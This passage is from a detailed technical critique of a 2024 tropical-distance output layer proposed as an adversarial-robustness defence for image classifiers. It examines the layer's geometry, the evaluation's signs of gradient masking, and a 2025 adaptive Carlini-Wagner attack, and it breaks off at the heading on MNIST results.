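Pasque and colleagues moved the layer from the beginning of the network to the end. Its inputs are now the outputs of 64 ReLUs, so the biological reason for ignoring a constant added to every input no longer applies. The invariance still hinders an attacker, because raising all the features equally has no effect, but this removes only one direction out of 64.

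### Why the designers expected robustness

One of their reasons is an analogy with "low-rank" defences. A matrix has low rank when all its rows are combinations of a few patterns, and a low-rank approximation of an image keeps its broad structure but loses fine detail. Pasque and colleagues cite three defences that impose low rank through matrix completion, model compression and tensor decomposition. They conclude that low rank "seems to be the universal key for adversarial robustness". The tropical metric tends to favour sparse structures in other machine-learning problems, so they expected it to help here too.

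At least one of the three precedents, the matrix-completion defence ME-Net, had already been shown to be weaker than its original evaluation suggested. ME-Net randomly drops pixels from an image and fills the gaps by low-rank estimation before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original evaluation on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and found 35% robust accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of dropped pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15%, and to 13% for a version with a different estimation method. Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave 32%, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training reached alone. The underlying classifier, attacked without the pixel-dropping step, kept about 10% accuracy, which is unusual for a network without adversarial training. Training on low-rank images may therefore help a little, but this is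 weak support for a universal principle.

The analogy is also loose because the tropical layer does not simplify the image or reduce the rank of the features. It is sparse in that, for any given input, each distance depends on only two of the 64 features, the one that exceeds the centre's coordinate by the most and the one that exceeds it by the least (or falls furthest below it). The other 62 have no effect unless the input changes enough for one of their differences from the centre to become the largest or smallest.

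The second reason concerns the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Pasque and colleagues suggest "may not be able to reach the optimal attack" because of the discrete geometry of the decision boundary. If they are right, the attack's failure is a case of gradient masking and is not evidence that the boundary is further from ordinary images than it is in other networks.

### The shape of a tropical boundary

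*Tropical bisectors and Voronoi diagrams* (Criado, Joswig and Santos, 2019) studied these boundaries before the defence was proposed. It treats tropical distance as a norm on vectors, where two vectors count as equal if they differ by the same constant in every coordinate. The unit ball is the set of points where xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of coordinates. With three features it is a hexagon, and with four it is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. In general, for n features, it is the projection of an n-dimensional cube along its main diagonal.

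With n features, the ball has n(n − 1) flat faces (4,032 for 64 features), one for each choice of which feature attains the maximum and which attains the minimum. As long as those two features stay the same, the distance to a centre is an affine function. Each flat piece of a bisector therefore lies where an affine function for the first centre equals one for the second.

For example, the boundary formed by the bisector of (0, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0) has five straight segments when the third feature is zero.

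| Range of x₁ | Boundary |
|---|---|
| below 0 | x₂ = x₁ − 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | x₂ = 2x₁ − 2 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | x₂ = x₁ − 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | x₂ = 2x₁ − 3 |
| above 2 | x₂ = x₁ − 1 |

A linear last layer would separate two classes with a single line here, and with one flat hyperplane in higher dimensions. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of pieces in a tropical bisector. For d + 1 features it is

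d⁴/6 + 5d²/6 − d + 1.

The bound is 5 for three features, which the example attains. It is 1,153 for ten features and 2,628,739 for the 64 features of the 2024 networks. The fourth power arises because each piece involves four choices, a maximum and a minimum for each of the two centres.

The count depends on which features attain the extremes, so several pieces can lie on one straight line. The diagonal boundary of the first example has three such pieces, which meet where x₁ = x₂ = −5 and where x₁ = x₂ = 5. A boundary with millions of pieces can run just as close to the data as a flat one, so the bound describes how complicated the boundary may be but not where it lies.

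### When ties fill a whole region

Under tropical distance, unlike Euclidean distance, the points equidistant from two distinct centres can also fill a whole region. For example, the point (3, −2, 0) is at distance 3 − (−2) = 5 from the centre (0, 0, 0). Subtracting a second centre, (1, 1, 0), from the point gives (2, −3, 0), so that distance is also 5. The two distances are equal at every point with x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ 0, and at every point with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1. The bisector consists of these two infinite quarter-planes and the short segment that joins their corners. Throughout the quarter-planes the two classes have equal scores, so the network can choose between them only by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

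To see the cause, suppose that features k and l are the extremes for both centres, a and b. The terms in xₖ and xₗ then cancel from the difference between the distances:

d(x, b) − d(x, a) = (aₖ − bₖ) − (aₗ − bₗ).

The result is constant, and it is zero if a − b has the same entry in positions k and l. Criado and colleagues say that two points are in weak general position if no hyperplane parallel to a face of the unit ball contains both. For the tropical ball, this means all entries of a − b are different. They prove that a bisector contains a full-dimensional region exactly when weak general position fails. It fails for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), whose difference has two equal entries, and holds for (5, −5, 0) and (−5, 5, 0), whose difference is (10, −10, 0).

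Their stronger condition, general position, requires that small movements of the points neither create nor destroy pieces of the bisector. The diagonal example does not meet it, because its boundary has three pieces in a line, and almost any small movement of a centre breaks that line into five segments at slightly different angles. Pasque and colleagues consider this sensitivity mild compared with the drastic change that occurs when centres pass through a position with a full-dimensional tie.

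The paper illustrates the drastic case by classifying all boundaries between (0, 0, 0) and (1, w, 0). It gives the boundary as the straight line x₂ = w/2 for every w above 1, but the whole boundary lies on that line only when w = 2. With w = 4, for example, the point (10, 2, 0) is on the line, although its distances to the two centres are 10 and 11. Similarly, the paper gives the line x₁ = ½ for w between 0 and 1, but this is the whole boundary only at w = ½. The jump it describes at w = 1 does occur. The point (10, −10, 0) is 20 from the first centre, and its distance to the second is 20.02 at w = 1.02 but 19.98 at w = 0.98. Changing w by 0.04 therefore reassigns this point, and almost the whole quarter-plane around it, to the other class.

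Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, since Criado and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small adjustment puts any set of points in general position. Near-ties are harder to avoid. The difference between two centres has 64 entries, and if they were scattered at random over a range of 10, the closest two would typically be about 0.002 apart. Wherever those two features are the extremes for both centres, the margin between the classes is a constant 0.002. The boundary can be far away even when the margin is tiny. At w = 1.02, the point (10, −10, 0) has a margin of 0.02, but an attacker has to move some feature by about 5 to reach the boundary. The margin is also constant around the point, so an attack that follows the margin's slope has no direction to take.

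### What the theorems prove

The paper's theorems show that the decision boundary consists of flat pieces whose equations come from tropical balls around the centres, and that classes can tie across a full-dimensional region only if weak general position fails. For one centre per class, the boundary also lies inside a tropical hypersurface whose degree equals the number of features. A result from Criado and colleagues implies that each class's region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment from any of its points to the class centre. Moving features straight towards their own centre therefore never changes the classification, but the theorem gives no minimum distance that an attacker must move them in another direction to change it.

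Two further theorems are more relevant to robustness because they describe how far features are from their class centre. They assume that the features vary independently around the centre, each with the same normal distribution. One theorem gives the exact distribution of the tropical distance. The other shows that the probability of the distance exceeding r is at most the expected distance divided by r. For 64 features with a standard deviation of 1, the expected distance is about 4.7, so the bound for a distance of 10 is 47%, whereas the true probability under the same assumptions is less than one in a hundred million.

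Even a sharper bound would describe natural variation between images, but an attacker chooses the change and may succeed with a direction that random variation almost never takes. The assumption that features spread symmetrically around the centres is also doubtful. Pasque and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with only three features, which reached 97.5% test accuracy, and their plot suggests otherwise.

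None of the theorems bounds the distance from an image to the decision boundary. A simple construction, which does not appear in their paper, shows that no theorem about the tropical layer alone could do so. Take any ordinary classifier and use its logits z₁, …, z_K as the features of a tropical layer. Give class c the centre with M in position c and zeros elsewhere, where M is larger than any gap between two logits. Pixel values have limits, so such an M exists. The tropical distance to centre c is then

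M + (largest of the other logits) − z_c.

The distance is below M for the class with the highest logit and above M for every other class. With logits (4, 1, 0) and M = 10, the distances are 7, 13 and 14, so the first class still wins.

The tropical network assigns every image the same class as the original, apart from exact ties, so it has all of the original's adversarial examples. If PGD easily fools a classifier, there is therefore an equally fragile version of it with a tropical last layer. Training might not produce such a network, but any advantage has to come from the features and centres that training selects, and the paper's theorems do not cover that selection.

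### What the layer can guarantee

The layer does provide a guarantee about features. The three-step derivation is again not from Pasque and colleagues. Suppose an attacker can move each feature by at most t.

1. Each difference xᵢ − aᵢ changes by at most t, so its maximum and minimum over the features each change by at most t. The tropical distance to any centre therefore changes by at most 2t.
2. The margin m is the difference between two such distances, so it changes by at most 4t.
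3. The predicted class stays the same as long as 4t < m, that is, while the features move by less than m/4 in ℓ∞.

In the first example the margin was 8, which gives a radius of 2. Moving the features from (3, −1, 0) to (1, 1, 0) changes no feature by more than 2, and the new point is at distance 10 from both centres. The bound is therefore tight, because no larger multiple of m would be safe for every input. It can still be very loose for particular inputs. At the near-tie with w = 1.02, it guarantees a radius of 0.005, about a thousandth of the true distance. The trainable biases don't affect the argument, because they cancel when only the features change.

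This bound gives a better reason to expect robustness than the low-rank analogy. The linear explanation of adversarial examples applies fully to an ordinary last layer. With weights of equal size on 64 features, a coordinated attack moves the margin about eight times as far as random noise of the same size. In the tropical layer, at most four features affect the margin between two classes at any one point. Random changes of +t or −t to the features typically move this margin by about 2t, and the worst attack moves it by 4t, however many features there are.

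However, the attacker changes pixels, and the layers before the tropical one still compute weighted sums. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the base network, with ℓ∞ as the norm for both pixels and features. A pixel perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most Lε, so the prediction is safe for

ε < m / (4L).

This guarantee is useful only if L is small enough. Pasque and colleagues observed tropical distances mostly between 5 and 30, so the largest margin we can expect is about 25. An image with that margin is guaranteed against their MNIST budget of 0.1 only if L is at most 62.5. For a margin of 5, the limit falls to 12.5.

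Ordinary layers can easily exceed these values. In the MNIST network, each neuron in the second and third convolutional layers and in the fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of 576 numbers. If the weights had an average size of 0.05, one such layer could magnify a change by a factor of up to 28.8, and the three together by up to almost 24,000. The true L is probably much smaller, because one perturbation is unlikely to be the worst case for every layer at once. But nobody has measured L for these networks, and the product of the layers' factors is too large to give a useful certificate.

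Training does nothing to keep the base network's Lipschitz constant L small. Doubling the weights and biases of the last base layer, along with the centres and biases of the tropical layer, doubles every distance and every margin. This lowers the cross-entropy on images that the network already classifies correctly, so minimising the loss favours the change. But it also doubles L, which leaves the certified radius unchanged, and every adversarial example still works. The m/4 bound would give a useful certificate for images only if the base network had a known and small Lipschitz constant, as networks built from ℓ∞ distances do.

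## The attacks run on the tropical network in 2024

No theorem about the tropical layer guarantees a minimum distance that an attacker must move an image, so the evidence for its robustness is experimental. Pasque and colleagues trained networks with the same base layers but different output layers or training methods, then ran five attacks on the test images of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Networks and attacks

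The experiments compare the tropical layer with an ordinary linear layer, used in the network labelled ReLU, and with a maxout layer. The maxout layer adds two banks of 1,000 ReLUs each. Each class score is the largest of 100 outputs from the first bank minus the largest of 100 from the second. On MNIST, the maxout network has 241,424 trainable parameters, more than twice as many as the other two networks, which have 112,074 each.

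Pasque and colleagues trained each type of network both normally and adversarially with ℓ∞ PGD. As a further baseline, they trained ReLU networks with a maximum-margin regulariser (MMR), an extra term in the training loss that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. MMR required too much computation for the ResNet-50 used on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the MMR network completed only 15 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the others.

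The five attacks are PGD in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, CW, SPSA and SLIDE. SLIDE is an ℓ1 variant of PGD that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step, here the top 1%.

| Attack | Budget on MNIST | Budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE (ℓ1) | 5.6 | 1.74 | 100 steps, step size 0.01 |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 2.8 | 0.87 | 100 steps, step size 0.01, random start |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 0.1 | 4/255 | 100 steps, step size 0.01, random start |
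| CW (ℓ2) | none | none | up to 1,000 steps for each of 10 values of c |
| SPSA (ℓ∞) | 0.1 | 4/255 | 100 steps, 128 random samples per gradient estimate |

The ℓ2 budget is the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget, so any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget. A network's true error therefore can't be lower under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budget. Where the measured error is lower under the ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 attack has missed adversarial examples within its budget.

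### The case for the defence

The table gives the errors of the normally trained networks as a percentage of the test set, including images that the network already got wrong without an attack. The figure in brackets is the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations that CW found.

| Dataset | Network | No attack | SLIDE | PGD, ℓ2 | CW | PGD, ℓ∞ | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 0.99 | 20.93 | 36.39 | 99.25 (2.28) | 16.44 | 30.33 |
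| MNIST | Maxout | 0.81 | 56.74 | 92.37 | 99.41 (2.22) | 39.78 | 29.45 |
| MNIST | Tropical | 0.71 | 15.01 | 27.59 | 5.97 (1.48) | 8.74 | 3.91 |
| SVHN | ReLU | 9.96 | 43.42 | 66.85 | 94.92 (0.63) | 61.88 | 85.67 |
| SVHN | Maxout | 10.54 | 67.01 | 96.52 | 94.38 (0.47) | 95.88 | 92.51 |
| SVHN | Tropical | 10.56 | 42.04 | 75.17 | 42.20 (0.82) | 68.65 | 36.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 29.61 | 54.51 | 88.60 | 85.48 (0.55) | 86.72 | 83.79 |
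| CIFAR-10 | Maxout | 27.74 | 54.48 | 97.92 | 86.32 (0.53) | 95.31 | 85.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tropical | 29.13 | 51.81 | 73.39 | 60.1 (0.87) | 71.54 | 59.86 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tropical network had the lowest error under all five attacks, which covered three different norms, although it was trained without adversarial examples. It cut the ℓ∞ PGD error from 16.44% to 8.74% on MNIST and from 86.72% to 71.54% on CIFAR-10. Under CW on MNIST, its error was 5.97%, compared with 99.25% for the ReLU network. The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, needed no extra parameters and hardly changed the training time.

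The SPSA results also support this. The tropical network had its lowest error under SPSA on MNIST and SVHN, and nearly its lowest on CIFAR-10. A defence that only spoils the network's gradients should do badly against SPSA, which doesn't need them.

The maxout results show that the advantage does not come from tropical arithmetic in general. A maxout score is one maximum minus another, and Pasque and colleagues note that this resembles their own layer, which subtracts a minimum from a maximum. Yet the maxout network had the highest error under both versions of PGD on every dataset, up to 97.92%.

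### The Carlini-Wagner result

The CW figures are poor evidence of robustness, even though they show the largest advantage for the tropical network. A thorough search with no perturbation budget would succeed on every image, but CW left 94% of the digits correctly classified on the tropical MNIST network.

The other attacks found many of the adversarial examples that CW missed. PGD in ℓ2 reached an error of 27.59% on the same network with perturbations no larger than 2.8. CW could have used every one of those perturbations, so it missed adversarial examples for more than a fifth of the test digits. Even PGD within the much tighter ℓ∞ budget produced more errors than CW. On SVHN, ℓ2 PGD reached 75.17% with perturbations of at most 0.87, whereas CW reached 42.20% with perturbations that averaged 0.82. CW's mean perturbation sizes are therefore unreliable estimates of the distance to the tropical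 network's boundary. On MNIST, the mean of 1.48 also isn't comparable with the ReLU network's 2.28, because it covers only the few digits on which CW succeeded, and those may be the easiest.

CW also fell short of 100% success on the other networks, but probably for a different reason. The ReLU network still classified about 5% of SVHN images and 14.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Both figures are about half the network's error rate without an attack, and the maxout networks show the same ratio. This would happen if CW moved each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. An image that the network had misclassified would then often end up in its correct class. Pasque and colleagues ran CW from the public library CleverHans, and the library's documentation, *attacks module*, says that supplying labels is optional. If this explanation is right, CW changed the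 answer for practically every image on the ordinary networks. It cannot account for the tropical results, because the tropical network still classified 39.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after the attack and had misclassified only 29.13% beforehand.

The settings were also unusual. Pasque and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, 20 times the CleverHans default, and an initial c of 10, 1,000 times the default. They kept early abort on, which stops the descent once progress stalls. Carlini's reference code in *l2 attack* uses a learning rate of 0.01, with a comment that larger values converge faster to less accurate results. It also allows 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 and turns early abort off. The 2024 settings were good enough to fool the ReLU and maxout networks, so they can't be the whole explanation. But large steps and an early stop may hurt the attack more on a surface with many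 corners and flat stretches, and Pasque and colleagues report no attempt to tune CW for the tropical network.

### How strong was PGD?

PGD is the more useful test because it succeeded often on all the networks. However, it was weaker than it should have been, as the results for the ordinary networks show most clearly. On the MNIST ReLU network, SPSA reached an error of 30.33% and PGD only 16.44%, with the same norm and budget. On SVHN the figures were 85.67% and 61.88%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking, and here it happens on the baseline, which is supposed to have no defence.

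The most likely cause is saturation of the cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally raises. In 32-bit arithmetic, the winning class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's score disappears. SPSA works on the margin, which does not saturate. The logits of a ReLU network can grow far apart, especially after 100 passes through an easy dataset. The tropical network's margins are very unlikely to have exceeded 25, so saturation was probably less severe there.

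The ℓ2 results have the same problem. SPSA's perturbations on SVHN all fit within the ℓ2 budget, so the ReLU network's true ℓ2 error is at least 85.67%, but ℓ2 PGD found only 66.85%. On MNIST, the CW attack fooled the ReLU and maxout networks with perturbations of almost the same average size, 2.28 and 2.22. Yet ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2.8 gave an error of 36.39% on the ReLU network and 92.37% on the maxout network. If 36.39% were the ReLU network's true error, CW would have needed perturbations larger than 2.8 for nearly two-thirds of the digits and averaging less than 1.4 for the rest. PGD much more likely missed a large share of the ReLU network's adversarial examples.

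The step size could explain this. Implementations of ℓ2 PGD usually scale the gradient to unit length. If this attack did so, 100 steps of 0.01 would move it at most 1.0, too little to get from the centre of a ball of radius 2.8 to its edge. Starting from a random point would make little difference, because such a point in a 784-dimensional ball almost always lies near the surface, in a direction that doesn't help the attack. From there, the attack could move only about a third of the radius in a useful direction.

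Pasque and colleagues' printed formula for PGD uses the raw gradient instead. Each step is then 0.01 times as long as the gradient, so the attack moves quickly on a network with a steep loss and barely moves on one with a shallow loss. That would fit the gap between the maxout and ReLU networks. Either way, the tropical network's lead in ℓ2 on MNIST, 27.59% against 36.39%, is weak evidence of which boundary is further away. SLIDE may have had a similar problem. If each of its steps had an ℓ1 length of 0.01, it could use less than a fifth of its budget on MNIST.

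In ℓ∞ the steps were long enough, since a hundred steps of 0.01 can cross the MNIST budget several times. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 each step was 64% of the budget, which is rather coarse and makes it hard to settle on the best point. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) set the step to a quarter of the budget, ran PGD from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image. Pasque and colleagues mention a random start but no restarts.

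### Comparing the strongest attacks

Each attack gives only a lower bound on a network's true error, so it is fairer to compare networks using the most successful attack on each. For the ℓ∞ budget, that attack is either PGD or SPSA.

| Dataset | ReLU | Tropical | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.33% (SPSA) | 8.74% (PGD) | 21.59 |
| SVHN | 85.67% (SPSA) | 68.65% (PGD) | 17.02 |
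| CIFAR-10 | 86.72% (PGD) | 71.54% (PGD) | 15.18 |

This reverses the result on SVHN. Under PGD alone, the tropical network had a higher error than the ReLU network, 68.65% against 61.88%, and Pasque and colleagues conceded that it only matched standard networks under that attack. SPSA shows that PGD had greatly underestimated the ReLU network's error. The tropical network is ahead on all three datasets, so the defence did better than the PGD figures suggest.

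These errors are still only lower bounds, which a stronger attack could raise, and the tropical network's errors have more room to rise. SPSA made up for PGD's failures on the ReLU network, but no attack in the set does the same for the tropical network. Pasque and colleagues also report a single error for each network and attack, without the variation between training runs, so small differences mean little.

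The CIFAR-10 results are also open to doubt because the networks were poor classifiers. All three normally trained networks misclassified 28% to 30% of unaltered images, whereas Athalye and colleagues had trained a network to 95% accuracy on the same dataset six years earlier. Of the images each network had classified correctly, ℓ∞ PGD fooled the ReLU network on 81% and the tropical network on 60%. This gap is sizeable, but it may not carry over to a network with ordinary accuracy.

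### What adversarial training changed

| Dataset | Network | No attack | SLIDE | PGD, ℓ2 | CW | PGD, ℓ∞ | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU, adversarial | 0.61 | 9.81 | 15.34 | 99.55 (3.89) | 3.19 | 2.94 |
| MNIST | Tropical, adversarial | 0.66 | 11.15 | 12.37 | 22.38 (3.25) | 3.21 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | ReLU with MMR | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 99.46 (5.59) | 0.78 | 12.54 |
| SVHN | ReLU, adversarial | 9.41 | 29.76 | 42.77 | 95.05 (0.97) | 35.74 | 28.60 |
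| SVHN | Tropical, adversarial | 11.09 | 32.84 | 44.02 | 93.75 (0.94) | 37.20 | 31.04 |
| SVHN | ReLU with MMR | 12.69 | 27.81 | 31.82 | 93.76 (1.02) | 31.46 | 75.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU, adversarial | 32.01 | 42.30 | 67.46 | 85.31 (1.15) | 65.08 | 55.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tropical, adversarial | 31.69 | 42.57 | 67.08 | 66.35 (1.04) | 64.67 | 54.84 |

Adversarial training removed nearly all of the tropical layer's advantage under PGD. Under ℓ∞ PGD, the adversarially trained tropical and ReLU networks differed by 0.02 points on MNIST and 0.41 on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN the ReLU network was 1.46 points better. The largest remaining gain from the tropical layer was three points, for ℓ2 PGD on MNIST. A designer with enough compute for adversarial training therefore has little reason to add the layer. Using the tropical layer instead of adversarial training takes less compute but gave worse results in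 every PGD test. On SVHN, the normally trained tropical network had almost twice the error of the adversarially trained ReLU network.

The adversarially trained baselines were weak on CIFAR-10 as well. Their robust accuracy was about 35% at a budget of 4/255 (0.0157), whereas Athalye and colleagues report more than 70% at 0.015 for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. The networks that nearly tied on CIFAR-10 therefore reached about half the robustness that others had already achieved.

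The MMR networks did worse than the normally trained tropical ones on both MNIST and SVHN under the strongest ℓ∞ attack. On MNIST, MMR had the lowest ℓ∞ error under PGD, at 0.78%, but SPSA raised it to 12.54% within the same budget. Those SPSA perturbations also fit the ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 PGD error of 0.74% is far too low. On SVHN, SPSA raised the ℓ∞ error from 31.46% to 75.51%.

### How the designers explain the results

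Pasque and colleagues explain the CW result with a small example. The network has no hidden layers and two class centres in three dimensions, and the attack follows the slope of the difference between the two tropical distances. In some regions this slope is zero, so CW's penalty on distance from the original image pulls the attack back to where it started. They call the attack "rather inefficient" in this setting and conclude that their network is especially robust against CW. But the attack in this example fails because its search stalls, which is gradient masking.

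They suggest that adversarial training straightens the decision boundary and so cancels the effect of the tropical layer, and they conclude that it makes tropical networks less robust. Only the CW results support that conclusion, with error rising from 5.97% to 22.38% on MNIST and from 42.20% to 93.75% on SVHN. Under each of the other four attacks, adversarial training lowered the tropical network's error on all three datasets. The ℓ∞ PGD error on MNIST, for example, fell from 8.74% to 3.21%. The average size of CW's perturbations also rose, from 1.48 to 3.25. It is more plausible that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the inputs but made it easier for CW to find.

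### Which results masking would explain

Gradient masking readily explains the low CW errors and their rise after adversarial training. It may also explain the low SPSA errors, although SPSA is meant to detect masking. Both attacks search for inputs that reduce the margin, which a tropical layer can hold constant across a region of feature space. In these experiments each SPSA probe changed a pixel by 0.01, which may be too little to leave such a region.

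The cross-entropy depends on the distances to all ten centres, so it can have a slight slope where the margin is flat. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step even when the slope is slight. Consistent with this explanation, CW and SPSA produced fewer errors than either version of PGD on the normally trained tropical networks for every dataset. If flat margins are the cause, SPSA stalled for the same reason as CW, so its failure is not independent support for the defence.

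Masking is a less plausible explanation for the tropical network's lower ℓ∞ PGD errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD clearly had usable gradients there, since it raised the CIFAR-10 error from 29.13% to 71.54%, and the tropical network still leads the ReLU network when the strongest attacks are compared. Some of this lead could come from a decision boundary that is further from the images. Some could also come from PGD still stalling on certain images, perhaps because one coarse search without restarts was not enough.

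Pasque and colleagues could have narrowed this down with two easy tests that they did not report. One raises the ℓ∞ budget step by step to see whether the error under PGD climbs to 100%. The other runs the tropical network on adversarial examples made for the ReLU network, so it needs no gradients from the tropical layer.

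## The 2025 attack designed for the tropical layer

In March 2025 Gillian Grindstaff, Julia Lindberg, Daniela Schkoda, Miruna-Stefana Sorea and Ruriko Yoshida released *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, which contains an adaptive attack on the tropical network. Yoshida had also helped design the 2024 defence. Part of the paper counts the flat pieces of tropical bisectors, but the attack does not use this count. The rest examines why the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack fails on tropical networks and how to modify the attack so that it works.

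The abstract concedes that the tropical layer improves robustness when attackers have not adapted their attacks to the points where the layer has no derivative. The 2024 MNIST network still classified 94% of the digits correctly under the CW attack, and the new paper attributes this to a problem with the attacker's gradient descent.

### Where the gradient vanishes

CW reduces the margin by gradient descent, so it works only if the margin has a non-zero gradient. For features x and a class centre a, let k be the feature with the largest difference xᵢ − aᵢ and l the feature with the smallest. Near x, the tropical distance equals (xₖ − aₖ) − (xₗ − aₗ), so its gradient is +1 in position k, −1 in position l and 0 everywhere else. The margin is the difference between two such distances, so its gradient has at most four non-zero entries.

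The attack is most effective when the two distances have opposite gradients. For example, with centres (5, −5, 0) and (−5, 5, 0) and features (3, −1, 0), the distance to the first centre has gradient (−1, 1, 0) and the distance to the second has gradient (1, −1, 0). The margin's gradient is the second gradient minus the first, which is (2, −2, 0).

At the other extreme, the two gradients cancel. Pasque and colleagues mapped the regions where this happens for the centres (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0). At the point (−5, 5, 0), for example, the distance to the first centre is 5 − (−5) = 10. Subtracting the second centre leaves (−6, 4.5, 0), so that distance is 10.5 and the margin is 0.5. Both distances take their maximum from the second feature and their minimum from the first, so both have gradient (−1, 1, 0) and the margin's gradient is zero. Moving the first feature from −5 to −4 shortens both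 distances by 1 and leaves the margin at 0.5. The decision boundary is the line where the first feature equals 0.5 (with the third fixed at zero), so the attacker would have to move the first feature by 5.5 before the answer changed.

If the features are the attacker's input, as in this example, CW never moves from its starting point. Raising c, the weight on the margin, doesn't help, because c multiplies a slope of zero. Starting from a random point nearby doesn't help either, because the margin is also flat there.

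In this example, the margin is constant over most of the plane. It has six large flat zones, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on one side of the boundary and −0.5, −0.5 and −1 on the other. The margin changes only in the strips between these zones and where the strips meet. The strips are at most one unit wide because differences between the two centres' coordinates determine their widths. Flat zones should therefore matter most when features lie far from both centres compared with the distance between the centres. Neither paper reports how often this happens in a trained network.

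Two details can make the problem worse. CW follows the margin to the nearest wrong class, so it can stall on a terrace even if the margin to some other class has a slope. The features in the MNIST networks are also outputs of ReLUs, which pass no gradient back to the pixels when they are off. If the feature with the smallest difference from a centre is off, its −1 in the feature gradient doesn't reach the pixels, which may then receive a gradient from only two or three features, or from none.

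### Oscillation

Grindstaff and colleagues place more emphasis on a different problem, which arises where the gradient is not zero. Each step of gradient descent on a maximum reduces the largest entry without accounting for the others, so another entry may grow and become the new maximum. The next step then reduces that entry, and the first may grow again.

Their example is to minimise the larger of

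x₁² + 2x₂ and x₁² − 2.2x₂.

(The paper prints 2 in both expressions, but its gradient is for the version with 2.2.) The lowest value is 0, at (0, 0). When x₂ is positive, the first expression is larger and the gradient is (2x₁, 2). When x₂ is negative, the second is larger and the gradient is (2x₁, −2.2). Gradient descent from (1, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1 goes as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Larger expression |
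|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The first coordinate, x₁, shrinks by a fifth at every step, as it should. The second, x₂, jumps back and forth across zero, and the value that the descent is supposed to reduce rises at steps 4 and 6. Even after x₁ is almost zero, x₂ keeps moving by 0.2 or 0.22 per step without converging.

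The jumps are proportional to the step size. With steps of 0.01, x₂ would end up within about 0.022 of zero. The 2025 experiments used a learning rate of 0.1, the same as in 2024 and ten times the value in Carlini's reference code, so some of the oscillation may come from large steps. The paper reports no runs with smaller steps.

In a tropical network, the margin contains two maxima and two minima over the features, and a choice of the nearest wrong class. Grindstaff and colleagues expect the maxima and minima to cause oscillation, but consider the choice among classes mostly harmless because it involves only a few candidates. That distinction is doubtful for their own networks because, according to the appendix's list of layers, the tropical layer receives only ten features, and there are nine wrong classes. The tropical layer in the 2024 MNIST network received 64 features, so oscillation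 might be worse there.

Carlini and Wagner ran into the same problem in 2016, in the ℓ∞ version of their attack. That version penalises only the largest change to any pixel, so plain descent shrinks that change and lets the others grow. They replaced the maximum with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold. Whenever all the changes fall below the threshold, the attack multiplies the threshold by 0.9 and continues.

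### The modified attack

The 2025 attack applies this remedy to the tropical distance. Write zᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ for the differences between the features and a centre, and choose a threshold τ > 0. The modified distance is

Σ max(zᵢ − τ, 0) + Σ max(−zᵢ − τ, 0),

where both sums run over all features. The first sum replaces the maximum and includes every feature whose difference is above τ. The second replaces the minimum and includes every feature whose difference is below −τ. The gradient is +1 for each feature in the first group and −1 for each in the second, so a single step can act on many features.

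The two-expression example shows why this should help. At (1, 0.1) the expressions equal 1.2 and 0.78. With a threshold of 0.7, both count, and the gradient of their sum is (4, −0.2), because the slopes of 2 and −2.2 in the second coordinate nearly cancel. One step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.12). Almost all of the movement is in the first coordinate, and reducing that coordinate lowers both expressions. The larger expression is now 0.60, compared with 0.86 after one step of plain descent.

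The threshold starts at the seventh-largest absolute difference between the features and the correct centre, so six features normally count towards that distance at first. The attack multiplies the threshold by 0.9 whenever all the differences for both the correct and the wrong centres fall below it.

The second change is to run the search from ten random points on the surface of a small ball around the image and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner drew random starts from a ball whose radius equalled the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, so the starts could spread out further when an image was hard to attack.

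The search for the constant c started at 0.001, rather than 10 as in the 2024 experiments, and could go as high as 10¹⁰. The attack adjusted c every ten steps based on its progress. According to the appendix, c increased after both successes and failures. This is presumably a slip, because after a success an attacker would lower c to look for a smaller perturbation.

### Results on MNIST

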